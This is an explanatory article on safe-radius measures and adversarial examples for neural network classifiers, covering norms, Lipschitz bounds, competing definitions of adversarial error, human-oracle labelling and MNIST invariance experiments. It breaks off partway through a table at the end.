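# Safe-radius measures and local Lipschitz constants for neural network classifiers

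## Classifiers, norm balls and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that gives an input one of a fixed set of labels, such as a digit for a scanned number, or "malicious" or "legitimate" for a file. Neural networks do this very accurately on ordinary inputs, but a carefully chosen change, too small for a person to notice, can often make them give the wrong label. Safe-radius measures quantify this weakness for one input at a time, as the distance the input can move in the worst direction before the classifier gets the label wrong.

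*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) calls this distance the maximum safe radius and defines it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is roughly an altered input that changes the network's label but would not change a person's. In *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks*, Xu, Ruan and Huang (2020) use a human oracle, an idealised person whose labels the network ought to match, to decide which labels are wrong.

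Computing the maximum safe radius of a large network exactly is usually infeasible, so researchers bound it from above and below. If a search finds an adversarial example, the radius is at most the distance to that example. A proof that no adversarial examples exist within some distance shows that the radius is at least that large. Many of these proofs use a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the network's output can change as its input moves. Because the output must change by a certain amount before the label changes, this limit implies a minimum distance that the input must move.

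### From scores to a label

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers as input. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, for brightness, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. The network computes a numerical score, or logit, for each class and labels the input with the highest-scoring class.

The margin is the top class's score minus the runner-up's. If the scores for "cat", "dog" and "horse" are 5, 3 and 1, the label is "cat" and the margin is 2. To check whether the label stays the same as the image changes, we can keep "cat" fixed and subtract the highest of the other scores from its score at each step. The result is positive as long as the label is "cat" and negative once another class scores higher. That class need not be "dog", because the score for "horse" starts lower but may rise faster.

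The decision boundary consists of the inputs on which the top two scores tie. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the label changes abruptly there, even though the scores vary continuously. The mathematics of safe radii uses scores because the margin between the top two shrinks as an input approaches the boundary, while the label stays the same until the input crosses it.

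Many networks finish by turning the scores into probabilities. The usual tool is the softmax function, which raises the constant e to the power of each score and then divides each result by the sum of all of them:

p_j = e^(z_j) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_m))

Here z_j is the score of class j and m is the number of classes. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the label stays the same, but it does change the size of the lead. The margin between two scores has no upper limit, while the gap between two probabilities can never exceed 1. Xu and colleagues define a network as a function that outputs probabilities, and they base their measures on the gap between those probabilities. Two papers can therefore correctly report quite different leads for the same network on the same image.

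A network computes its scores from the input in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds constants, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function. A very common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), written max(0, x). Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, define it as a function that leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces anything else with 0. If a network contains only weighted sums and ReLUs, its scores change at a constant rate within each region of inputs, and that rate can change at the edge of a region.

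A network small enough to work out by hand shows the effect. It has a single input, t, and two hidden units (the numbers computed in between input and scores):

h1 = max(0, t)

h2 = max(0, t − 1)

There are two classes, A and B, with these scores:

A = 2 − h1 − 3·h2

B = 0

At t = 0 both hidden units are 0, so A scores 2 and B scores 0. The label is A and the margin is 2, which softmax would turn into probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Because B's score is always 0, A's lead over B is just A's score, and it has three straight pieces:

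| Input | h1 | h2 | A's lead over B | Change in the lead per unit of t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t below 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| t from 0 to 1 | t | 0 | 2 − t | −1 |
| t above 1 | t | t − 1 | 5 − 4t | −4 |

The lead is flat below 0, falls gently from 0 to 1, and falls four times as fast beyond 1, where the second hidden unit switches on. Someone who examined the network only near t = 0 would see the lead drop by at most 1 per unit of movement and would miss the steeper section beyond 1. The same problem occurs in real networks, where the inputs have thousands of dimensions.

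### Measuring a change

With one input there is only one sensible way to say how far it has moved. With many inputs there are several, and they disagree. A norm is a rule for boiling a whole list of changes down to a single size, and three norms cover most of the work on classifiers. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the individual changes. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square each change, add the squares, take the square root. The ℓ∞ norm keeps only the largest individual change and ignores the rest. Luo and colleagues give the general formula for a list of changes z_1, …, z_n as

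‖z‖_p = (|z_1|^p + … + |z_n|^p)^(1/p)

for any p from 1 upwards, with the largest |z_i| as the special case for p = ∞.

Suppose a greyscale image has four pixels, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Is it a bigger change to brighten all four pixels by 0.1 or to brighten only one pixel by 0.2?

| Change | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four pixels by 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| One pixel by 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

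Suppose one perturbation makes small changes across the whole image, another makes a large change in one place, and both have the same ℓ2 norm. The spread-out perturbation is then larger in the ℓ1 norm, and the concentrated one is larger in the ℓ∞ norm. All three norms are valid measures of size, but ℓ1 gives more weight to changes spread over many pixels, while ℓ∞ gives more weight to a large change in one place.

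A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of a given input. Xu and colleagues write it as B(x, d, p), where x is the centre, d is the radius and p specifies the norm used to measure distance. Only the ℓ2 ball is round. For a two-pixel image, the ℓ2 ball is a disc, the ℓ∞ ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, and the ℓ1 ball is a square standing on one corner. Part of a ball may lie outside the range of valid pixel values, so attacks on image classifiers usually keep every pixel between 0 and 1 as well as limiting the distance.

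So a radius means nothing until you know its norm, and with more inputs the gap between the norms gets much wider than in the four-pixel case. CIFAR-10 is a standard test set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. Each photograph is 32 pixels by 32, with three colour values per pixel, which according to Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, comes to 3,072 numbers. Suppose the ℓ∞ limit on a change is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and the brightest value. A change that uses the full allowance on all 3,072 numbers has an ℓ2 size of

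√3072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74

An ℓ2 ball needs a radius of about 1.74 to contain the whole ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. An ℓ2 ball that large also contains images far outside the ℓ∞ ball. For example, turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each. This change has an ℓ2 size of √3, or about 1.73, so it fits inside the ℓ2 ball, but its ℓ∞ size is 1, more than thirty times the limit of 8/255.

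The ℓ2 size of a change is never smaller than its ℓ∞ size and never more than √n times as large, where n is the number of inputs. A guarantee in one norm therefore implies a guarantee in the other, though the implied one may be weak. If a classifier's label is safe within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 photograph, it is also safe within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. In the other direction, an ℓ∞ guarantee of 8/255 ensures safety only up to an ℓ2 distance of 8/255, or about 0.03. These figures assume that pixel values run from 0 to 1. If they run from 0 to 255, the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 becomes 8.

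An image can have a large margin and still lie close to the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues tracked the margin of a ResNet-56, a conventional image network, as they moved a CIFAR-10 photograph towards the boundary. The margin dropped from 10.2 to 0 within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of that size, spread evenly over the photograph, would shift each colour value by about a third of one brightness step.

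### The first adversarial examples

The systematic study of such changes began in computer security, where attackers rewrite spam messages and malware files to get past filters and detectors. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) treats this as a minimisation problem. Its classifiers compute a number that is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious input and looks for the altered version with the lowest number within a set distance of the original. The attack takes many small steps, each in the direction in which the number falls fastest, and moves back to the edge of the permitted region whenever a step leaves it.

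Biggio and colleagues made a linear support vector machine, an older and simpler method than a neural network, mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7. Each image had 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers between 0 and 1. They limited the total change to an ℓ1 distance of 5000/255, about 19.6. They then turned to malware in PDF files, where an attacker can easily add content but can hardly remove any without breaking the file, and measured distance by the number of keywords added. An attacker with full knowledge of the system could get past the linear classifier almost every time by adding five to ten keywords.

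Neural networks seemed to hold up much better in the same test because the number that the attack was trying to lower hardly changed around many of the malicious files. The search had no slope to follow and stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a second term that drew the search towards known legitimate files, it was able to lower the number. The same problem can occur in the toy network above. The lead of A over B is flat at t = −1, so a search that starts there and relies on the slope will never move, although there are inputs with the label B further to the right. An attack may therefore fail because of its own limitations rather than because the network is robust.

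Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same weakness in image classifiers and introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that gives an image a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximate search. It succeeded on every image they tried, for all the networks they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals.

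In their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one small network with two hidden layers misread 1.64% of ordinary test digits. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root-mean-square, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. For a 784-pixel image, that is an ℓ2 distance of 0.058 × √784, or about 1.6. Since the search was approximate, the nearest misread image may be closer still. Random noise about five times as strong, at 0.3 per pixel, caused only 5% errors on the same network, so testing a classifier on randomly disturbed inputs can make it look far safer than it is.

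*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that a carefully chosen change does much more than a random one mainly because neural networks behave too much like linear functions. A rough calculation shows why that could be enough. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs, where every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. If each input shifts by 8/255, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, every shift raises the score, and the total increase is 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 4.8. If a coin toss decides each direction instead, the ℓ∞ size of the change is the same, but the shifts mostly cancel out and the score typically moves by less than 0.1.

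Szegedy and colleagues had also studied how much a network can amplify a small change. They treated AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, as a chain of layers and calculated an upper bound on each layer's Lipschitz constant, here the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the ℓ2 distance between two inputs. The bounds ranged from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and multiplying the bounds for all the layers gives a bound for the whole network. They noted that small bounds rule out adversarial examples up to a distance that depends on the margin, but large bounds do not show that such examples exist, because the network may never stretch a distance by that much.

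## Safety risk as disagreement with human judgement

A network's label should change when the picture changes enough. If someone retouches a photograph of a cat until it shows a dog, a network that still labels it "cat" has made a mistake. Xu and colleagues therefore define a safety risk as a mismatch between the network's decision and a person's, and they allow either the network or the person to be undecided.

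### Labels that can be 0

Write f_j(x) for the probability that the network gives class j on input x, and let k be the class with the highest probability. The labelling function l is

l(x) = k if f_k(x) exceeds every other class's probability by more than ε

l(x) = 0 otherwise

The user chooses the threshold ε. Suppose ε is 0.2. If the probabilities are 0.60 for "cat", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.10 for "horse", the label is "cat", because "cat" leads "dog" by 0.30. If they are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the lead is only 0.05, so the label is 0, although an ordinary classifier would still output "cat".

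In the toy network with classes A and B, this threshold puts a band of label 0 around the decision boundary at t = 1.25. The label is A up to about t = 1.15, then 0 up to about 1.35, and B beyond that. A larger ε widens the band. At t = 0, the probability of A exceeds that of B by about 0.76, so with ε = 0.8 even that input would get the label 0.

Xu and colleagues' human oracle, O, returns the label that a person would give an input, or 0 if the person cannot decide. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) has an earlier version, in which the oracle gives every class a number, as a network does, and has no separate value for "cannot decide". *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, uses an oracle with a "garbage class" for inputs that people consider impossible to label.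 The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also has a label 0, but reserves it for irrelevant or nonsensical inputs. Random static would get a 0 under both the textbook's definition and O. O also returns 0 for a blurred animal if a person cannot tell whether it is a cat or a deer, even though the image is not nonsensical.

The comparison starts from an input x on which the network and the person agree and neither is undecided, so l(x) = O(x) ≠ 0. It then moves to another input x̂ in a norm ball around x.

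### The nine combinations

The person and the network may each keep the original label, switch to another or be unable to decide, which makes nine combinations. The grid below starts from a photograph that both label "cat". Each cell gives Xu and colleagues' verdict on one combination, with an invented image as an example.

| | Person cannot decide | Person still sees a cat | Person now sees a dog |
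|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label is 0 | No error: the animal is blurred beyond recognition | Uncertainty example: the photograph has a faint speckle | Uncertainty example: the cat now has a dog's head |
| Network's label is still "cat" | Adversarial example: the animal is halfway between a cat and a dog | No error: the photograph is slightly brighter | Invariant example: the whole animal is redrawn as a dog |
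| Network has a new label | Adversarial example: the photograph is almost black, and the label is "ship" | Adversarial example: a faint pattern covers the photograph, and the label is "truck" | No error: a dog has replaced the cat, and the label is "dog" |

The middle column shows changes that a person would ignore. Brightening the photograph slightly leaves the label unchanged, as it should. The faint pattern that changes the label to "truck" produces a classic adversarial example. The speckle has a milder effect. It brings the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" within ε of each other, so the network no longer clearly favours one label for an image that a person can easily classify. Xu and colleagues introduced the term "uncertainty example" for this case.

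In the right-hand column, the picture has changed so that a person now sees a dog instead of a cat. A network that still outputs "cat" is too insensitive, and the image is an invariant example. Tramèr and colleagues show a real one, in which changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 but overly insensitive networks still output 3. If the network no longer outputs "cat" but has no clear prediction, the image is another uncertainty example, because the person clearly sees a dog.

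A person would decline to label an image from the left-hand column. The network should do the same, so the image counts as an adversarial example if the network confidently gives it any label, even the original one. This is broader than the usual definition, such as the one in the 2018 survey, which requires the person's label to stay the same. The survey also notes that an adversarial example "does not necessarily involve an adversary", since rain or a spelling mistake can also make the network disagree with a person.

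A straight line from the original photograph to an altered one that the network confidently labels "truck" must cross a decision boundary, because the top class's lead shrinks to zero somewhere along the line. Every decision boundary is surrounded by a band of label 0, so if a person would see a cat all the way along, the line reaches an uncertainty example before the adversarial one. In the toy network, for someone who would always answer A, uncertainty examples begin about 1.15 away from t = 0 and adversarial examples about 1.35 away.

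Xu and colleagues also describe uncertainty examples as lying near the point where all the decision boundaries meet, which is a much stricter condition. Probabilities of 0.49, 0.48 and 0.03 give the label 0 at any reasonable threshold, but the third class is far less likely than the other two.

### When asking for help is dangerous

Xu and colleagues treat an undecided network as a safety risk, even though handing a hard case to a person is normally the cautious thing to do. They defend this with an example of shared driving, in which a person lets a car do most of the driving and expects to take over only when necessary. An adversarial example occurs when the system confidently chooses the wrong action or carries on when it should have asked for help. An uncertainty example occurs when the system hands back control in a situation that the driver believes it can easily handle, so the driver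 has stopped concentrating and is not ready. Xu and colleagues mention incidents involving Tesla and Uber here but do not analyse them.

In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compared eight image classifiers with groups of human annotators. They took a different view of a similar situation, in which the annotators all agreed and the classifiers did not, and described the unnecessary human review that would follow as "a cost in efficiency rather than safety".

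The two positions fit different settings. An image in a review queue can wait for a reviewer, but a car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres every second while its driver works out what is happening. So whether an uncertainty example is dangerous depends on what happens after the network fails to decide, which the grid does not show.

### Probabilities that rise too far

Xu and colleagues have one more kind of risk, which does not require any label to change. A reachability example is an altered input on which the probability of some class j has risen by at least a set amount:

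f_j(x̂) ≥ f_j(x) + ε

when a person would expect such a rise to be impossible for so small a change. This ε is the size of the rise, and it need not equal the threshold in the labelling function, although Xu and colleagues use the same letter for both.

Suppose a network that screens photographs of skin gives "malignant" a probability of 0.05, and a barely visible change to the photograph raises it to 0.40. "Benign" is still more probable, at 0.60. If the labelling threshold is 0.1, the label stays "benign" and the grid shows no error, but a clinic that investigates anything above 0.30 would now investigate this patient.

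The name comes from reachability analysis, the study of what outputs a network can produce from a given region of inputs. One example in the 2018 survey is finding the highest confidence that a particular label can reach. A human oracle that returns only labels cannot determine how large a rise in confidence is acceptable, so someone has to choose the class and the limit separately.

### Cases that the grid handles badly

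If the retouched photograph clearly shows a dog and the network labels it "truck", both the person's label and the network's have changed, so the image falls in the bottom right cell and counts as no error. The grid compares each new label only with the old one, not with the other new label. In a ten-class problem, that cell covers 81 combinations of new labels, and the person and the network agree in only nine of them.

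Xu and colleagues carefully word their explanation of the "no error" cells, saying that no obvious error can be inferred there. Still, the network has plainly made a mistake about the dog. The 2018 survey's simpler definition of erroneous behaviour, that the network's top label differs from the person's on the same input, would catch it. Splitting the cell according to whether the new labels match would also solve the problem. The problem never arises with only two classes, because there is just one other label to switch to, and it makes no difference in a ball so small that a person would give every image in it the same label.

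The definition does not apply to inputs that the network misclassifies before any perturbation, because they fail the condition l(x) = O(x) ≠ 0. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) also excludes these inputs, on the grounds that a mistake on the original input is an ordinary classification error and calling it adversarial would confuse two different problems.

Assessing only correctly classified inputs is sensible, but it makes the result depend on which input one starts from. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises the case of a misclassified input with a correctly classified neighbour. For example, a classifier might label one photograph of a cat "truck" and an almost identical one "cat". The "truck" photograph is an adversarial example if one starts from the "cat" photograph, but there is nothing to assess if one starts from the "truck" photograph itself.

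The number of excluded inputs can be large. In Singh and Pakrashi's study, the smallest MobileNetV3 network, a compact image classifier, reached 92.95% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test photographs and 77.86% on FER+, a set of faces labelled by emotion. About 7% of the photographs and 22% of the faces would therefore have no safe radius under Xu and colleagues' definition, not counting the images on which the network's lead is too small. Reports of an average radius over the remaining images should always include the accuracy, because a poor classifier may otherwise look safe.

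### Which human?

The oracle assigns one label to each image, although people often disagree about which label is right. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, measured this disagreement on the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10. They recruited 2,571 people online, each of whom labelled 200 photographs by choosing from ten labels. After removing 14 people who had failed attention checks, they had 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per photograph. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, records the share of votes for each label instead of a single correct answer.

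Singh and Pakrashi found that the annotators were unanimous on only about 36% of these photographs, but a single stray vote out of 51 is enough to break unanimity. Their measure of disagreement runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when the votes are spread evenly over all ten labels. One dissenting vote scores about 0.04, and the average over all the photographs was 0.075. Most of the disagreement is therefore slight, although some photographs do divide people.

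Building an oracle from these votes requires deciding how much agreement is enough. If the oracle returned 0 whenever the vote was not unanimous, it would rule out about 64% of the test photographs as starting points. If it always followed the most popular label, it would rule out almost none.

The choice between a majority vote and a stricter agreement threshold also affects whether an altered image counts as an error. Tramèr and colleagues counted an altered digit as having changed its meaning only if more than 70% of their human labellers agreed on a new label. Suppose an altered photograph of a cat gets 60% of the votes for "dog" and 40% for "cat", and the network confidently labels it "dog". If the majority decides, the human label is also "dog" and there is no error. If the oracle returns 0 below 70% agreement, the same image is an adversarial example, because the network is confident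 about an image on which too few people agree.

A divided vote also does not mean that individual people were undecided. Peterson and colleagues' participants had to choose one of the ten labels, so the data do not show who was unsure. Half of a group may be certain that they see a cat while the other half are just as certain they see a dog. The oracle would have to output 0 in this case, although nobody was undecided.

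The 2018 survey treats human disagreement as noise by leaving labelling errors out of its definition, on the grounds that they are part of the error that no classifier can avoid. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) cites evidence that people draw the lines between categories differently, even in visual tasks, and argues that the full set of votes is a much better guide than any one annotator's answer. If these differences are systematic, asking more people gives a more accurate picture of the disagreement but does not produce a single correct label.

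Networks trained in the usual way do not reproduce this disagreement well. Singh and Pakrashi's eight classifiers all gave the same label on 50.4% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs even though the annotators were divided. That label was nearly always the annotators' most common choice, and it was wrong for only 8 of those 5,044 photographs. But the classifiers were unanimous on 78% of the photographs that divided people, compared with 93% of those that did not, so their agreement was a poor sign that an image was clear to people. The uncertainty of individual classifiers was only weakly related to human disagreement, with rank correlations of about 0.24 to 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the photographs.

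These results concern unaltered photographs, and agreement among eight networks is different from a large lead in one. Even so, they give little reason to expect a network's label to become 0 exactly where a person's would. Training networks on the full distribution of human votes can help. When Peterson and colleagues did this, the networks' probabilities moved closer to the human ones, and the networks became considerably less confident on images they misclassified.

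### Rival definitions of an adversarial example

Much of the literature has no label 0 and simply asks whether the network's prediction on the altered input is wrong. The difficulty is what to compare it with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the existing definitions into three groups. Let h be the classifier, c the true labelling, x the original input and x′ the altered one:

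- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The classifier's label differs from the one it gave originally.
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier's label differs from the true label of the original.
- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier's label differs from the true label of the altered input.

All three definitions agree if the classifier labels the original input correctly and the alteration does not change the true label. Otherwise they can conflict. Suggala and colleagues use a stricter definition that builds in both assumptions: the classifier must label the original correctly, a reference classifier such as human vision must give both inputs the same label, and the classifier must get the altered input wrong.

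The table below uses the photograph of the cat to show where the verdicts differ. In each row, the network labelled the original correctly, and "yes" means the altered image counts as adversarial. The "Strict" column applies the definition with both assumptions built in, and the last column gives the result from the nine-cell grid.

| True label now | Network's label now | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Strict | Nine-cell grid |
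|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | truck | yes | yes | yes | yes | adversarial |
| dog | dog | yes | yes | no | no | no error |
| dog | cat | no | no | yes | no | invariant |
| dog | truck | yes | yes | yes | no | no error |

In the second row, the network correctly recognises the cat and then the dog, but the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions count the second answer as a failure. Diochnos and colleagues note that even a perfect classifier can have a high adversarial risk under these two definitions. Its risk is always zero under the error-region definition.

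Several theoretical papers had reached the well-known conclusion that a classifier cannot be both highly accurate and robust. Suggala and colleagues trace this conclusion to definitions of robustness that penalise every nearby change of label. If two very close inputs have different true labels, an accurate classifier must change its label between them, and so counts as fragile under such a definition. They prove that the conflict disappears under their own definition if the reference classifier has the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. Minimising ordinary error and adversarial risk together then yields a classifier with that same lowest error rate. The proof assumes that the minimisation can choose any classifier, however complicated, so it does not show that training a real network on limited data will achieve both aims.

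The distances given by the definitions can also differ enormously. Diochnos and colleagues study a simple problem in which every input is a list of bits, all lists are equally likely, and distance is the number of bits flipped. Suppose that the true label is 1 only when five particular bits are all 1, but a learned classifier outputs 1 only when those five bits and 95 irrelevant ones are all 1. They found that FIND-S, a standard algorithm for this problem, often ends up with far too many conditions in this way.

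On a typical input, about half of the 100 bits are 0, and the classifier outputs 0. To change its prediction, an attacker has to flip every zero, which takes 50 flips on average. Flipping just the zeros among the five relevant bits, 2.5 on average, makes the true label 1, but the classifier still outputs 0 and is now wrong. The average distance to a failure is therefore 50 under prediction change, about 48.5 under corrupted instance and 2.5 under error region. The classifier looks very robust under prediction change because its output usually stays the same when the true label changes.

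Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition for general use, and it matches the ordinary meaning of a mistake most closely. However, checking it requires the true label of every altered input, which for images means asking people to judge new pictures. Checking for prediction change requires only the network. All three definitions remain in use, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) presents them side by side.

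Researchers have dealt with the missing human labels in different ways. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) takes perfect human perception as the ideal but accepts a "pragmatic compromise" in which the network should give an altered input the same label as a correctly labelled input that is close enough to it. *SCOOTER* (2025) covers alterations that are not bounded by a norm, such as changes to an image's colours or style, so it cannot use closeness in place of human judgement. Its definition requires that a human annotator would give the original and altered images the same label. Methods that compute a safe radius generally rely on closeness, which works only if the ball of that radius around the original image contains no image that a person would label differently.

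## Whether a norm ball contains only inputs that look the same

Xu and colleagues also rely on closeness when they move from risks to radii. They define a risk by comparing the network's label with the human oracle's, but they call a norm ball safe as long as the network's label is constant throughout it:

l(x̂) = l(x) for every x̂ in B(x, d, p)

The oracle O does not appear in this condition. To conclude that the network and a person agree throughout the ball, we need a second one:

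O(x̂) = O(x) for every x̂ in B(x, d, p)

The constant-human-label premise is that a norm ball contains only inputs that look the same to people. This is a claim about people, so a proof about the network cannot establish it. Brau and colleagues similarly stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

If the premise fails, a radius based on the network's label can be too large or too small. Without the band of label 0, the toy network's label changes from A to B at t = 1.25, so the radius around t = 0 is 1.25. If a person would answer B from t = 1 onwards, every input between 1 and 1.25 is an invariant example, and the true safe distance is only 1. If the person instead switches at 1.25, the person and the network agree everywhere and there is no risk at any distance, but the radius is still 1.25.

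How far the premise holds depends on the input. Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that turns x into an image of another class, as judged by people:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is a class other than O(x) }

The definition of ε*(x) excludes images that nobody can label. Xu and colleagues include them, because a network that confidently labels such an image has made an error. The premise that a norm ball contains only inputs that look the same may therefore fail at a distance shorter than ε*(x).

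No single radius works for all images. If a photograph of a cat gradually morphs into one of a dog, a person's label for it must change at some point, and even a tiny ball around an image just before that point contains images the person would label differently. Most ordinary test images are clearer than that, so the important comparison in practice is between their ε*(x) and the radii that researchers use.

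### Digits that change within the ball

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a norm ball around an MNIST image contains only inputs that look the same. It looked for small changes that people would notice and networks would ignore. The same five researchers extended the experiment a year later, with Tramèr as first author.

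The search starts from a test digit, say an 8, and goes through the training images of all the other digits. It rotates each one by up to 20 degrees, shifts it by up to 6 pixels, shears and resizes it, and keeps whichever version comes closest to the 8. If the closest image is a 3, the difference between the two images shows which pixels have to change to turn the 8 into that 3.

One version of the attack limits the number of pixels changed, called the ℓ0 size (not strictly a norm). It sorts the pixels that differ between the original and the target digit into clusters, tries every combination of clusters, and uses a generative model to estimate which result looks most like a real digit. Successful attacks changed 25.9 of the 784 pixels on average. The other version uses the ℓ∞ norm and blends the original towards the target digit, changing each pixel's value by at most 0.3, or 0.4 in the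 later paper. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A change counted as a success if at least 70% of the people gave the digit the same new label. Everyone gave the same answer on 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

| Limit on the change | Method | Digits with a new human label |
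|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average | search | 55% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | search | 21% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | search | 37% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

Some of these figures are a little uncertain. Jacobsen and colleagues report 48 successes out of 100 for ℓ0 and 14 for ℓ∞ at 0.3 in their text, but 55% and 21% in their table. The higher figures may include digits whose most common label changed but had less than 70% agreement.

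More importantly, a person with an image editor found a different digit in the ball 88% of the time, while the search found one 37% of the time at the same radius. The ball may therefore still contain a different digit when the search fails. At a radius of 0.4, the premise that the ball contains only inputs that look the same seems to fail for nearly every MNIST digit.

Most MNIST pixels are close to either 0 (black) or 1 (white), so changing each pixel by up to 0.4 can add new strokes in dark grey and dim the old white ones to 0.6, and a person notices both. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a simple classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Rounding turns 0.4 back into 0 and 0.6 back into 1, which makes the classifier extremely robust in the ℓ∞ norm but also unable to tell a 1 from a 4 whose extra strokes are dark grey. At a radius of 0.5, the ball around every digit contains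 inputs that look different, because it includes the uniformly grey image with every pixel at 0.5.

Xu and colleagues also use these radii. They show an uncertainty example from an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.4 around an MNIST digit and write that a person should give it the original label, but they report no study with human participants. They may be right about that image, since they designed their search to confuse the network rather than to change the digit. However, the premise that inputs in the ball look the same has to hold for every image in it, and at radius 0.4 it does not.

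### Robust networks that miss the change

An altered digit is an invariant example only if the network keeps the old label. Tramèr and colleagues compared an ordinary network with five that other researchers had designed or trained to resist attacks. The table shows how each network did against an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.3, which tries to change the network's label, and how often it agreed with people on digits that had been altered within the same limit and that people now labeled differently.

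| Network | Correct under ordinary attack | Agrees with people on changed digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 33% |
| Trained on ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3 | 92% | 0% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
| ℓ0 Sparse | 8% | 19% |
| Trained on ℓ2 attacks of size 2 | 1% | 5% |

The two networks that best resisted the ordinary attack never recognised the new digit. The ordinary network is still not a good choice, because the attack defeated it every time. The pattern is also not perfectly regular, since the ℓ2-trained network did badly on both tests. The right-hand column is based on only about 21 digits whose human label had changed at this radius, so 33% is roughly seven digits. In the 2019 paper, the undefended network agreed with people on none of the changed digits, the same result as the robust networks.

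A second experiment gives better evidence. Tramèr and colleagues trained otherwise similar networks on ℓ∞ attacks with limits from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger limits agreed with people less often on the changed digits, and even those trained with limits below 0.1 agreed less often than an undefended network did.

They also tested a network whose developers had proved that it kept the correct label on at least 87% of the MNIST test digits under every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the search had altered within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human label only 63% of the time. People had changed their label on 37 of these digits, so a network that never changed its answer would show about the same agreement. On the 50 hand-altered digits, agreement with the human label fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.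 The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees a constant network label in balls where the human label changes.

A network can be this insensitive and still do very well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain why with a simplified problem in which two of the inputs matter:

- x₁ is +1/2 or −1/2, and its sign is the true label.
- x₂ is +1 or −1, and in the collected data its sign nearly always matches the true label.

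A network that uses only x₂ might be right 99% of the time. It also seems extremely robust, because an ℓ∞ change of 0.99 cannot flip the sign of x₂. But a change slightly larger than 1/2 can flip the sign of x₁, which changes the true label but not the network's prediction.

In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be a feature like x₂. It doesn't define an 8, but it predicts 8s fairly well in this dataset, and changes of up to 0.4 hardly affect it. MNIST digits are also centred and straightened, so few test images would reveal the mistake of relying on such a feature. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits during training, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained for large radii still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

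### Familiar images outside the ball

Norm balls also leave out many images that look almost the same as the original. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give two CIFAR-10 photographs as examples, a dog and a horse. A slight shift and rotation leaves each animal easy to recognise, but a network then labels the dog "cat" and the horse "truck". The distances from the originals are enormous:

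| Measure | Distance after the shift and rotation | Largest possible distance |
|---|---|---|
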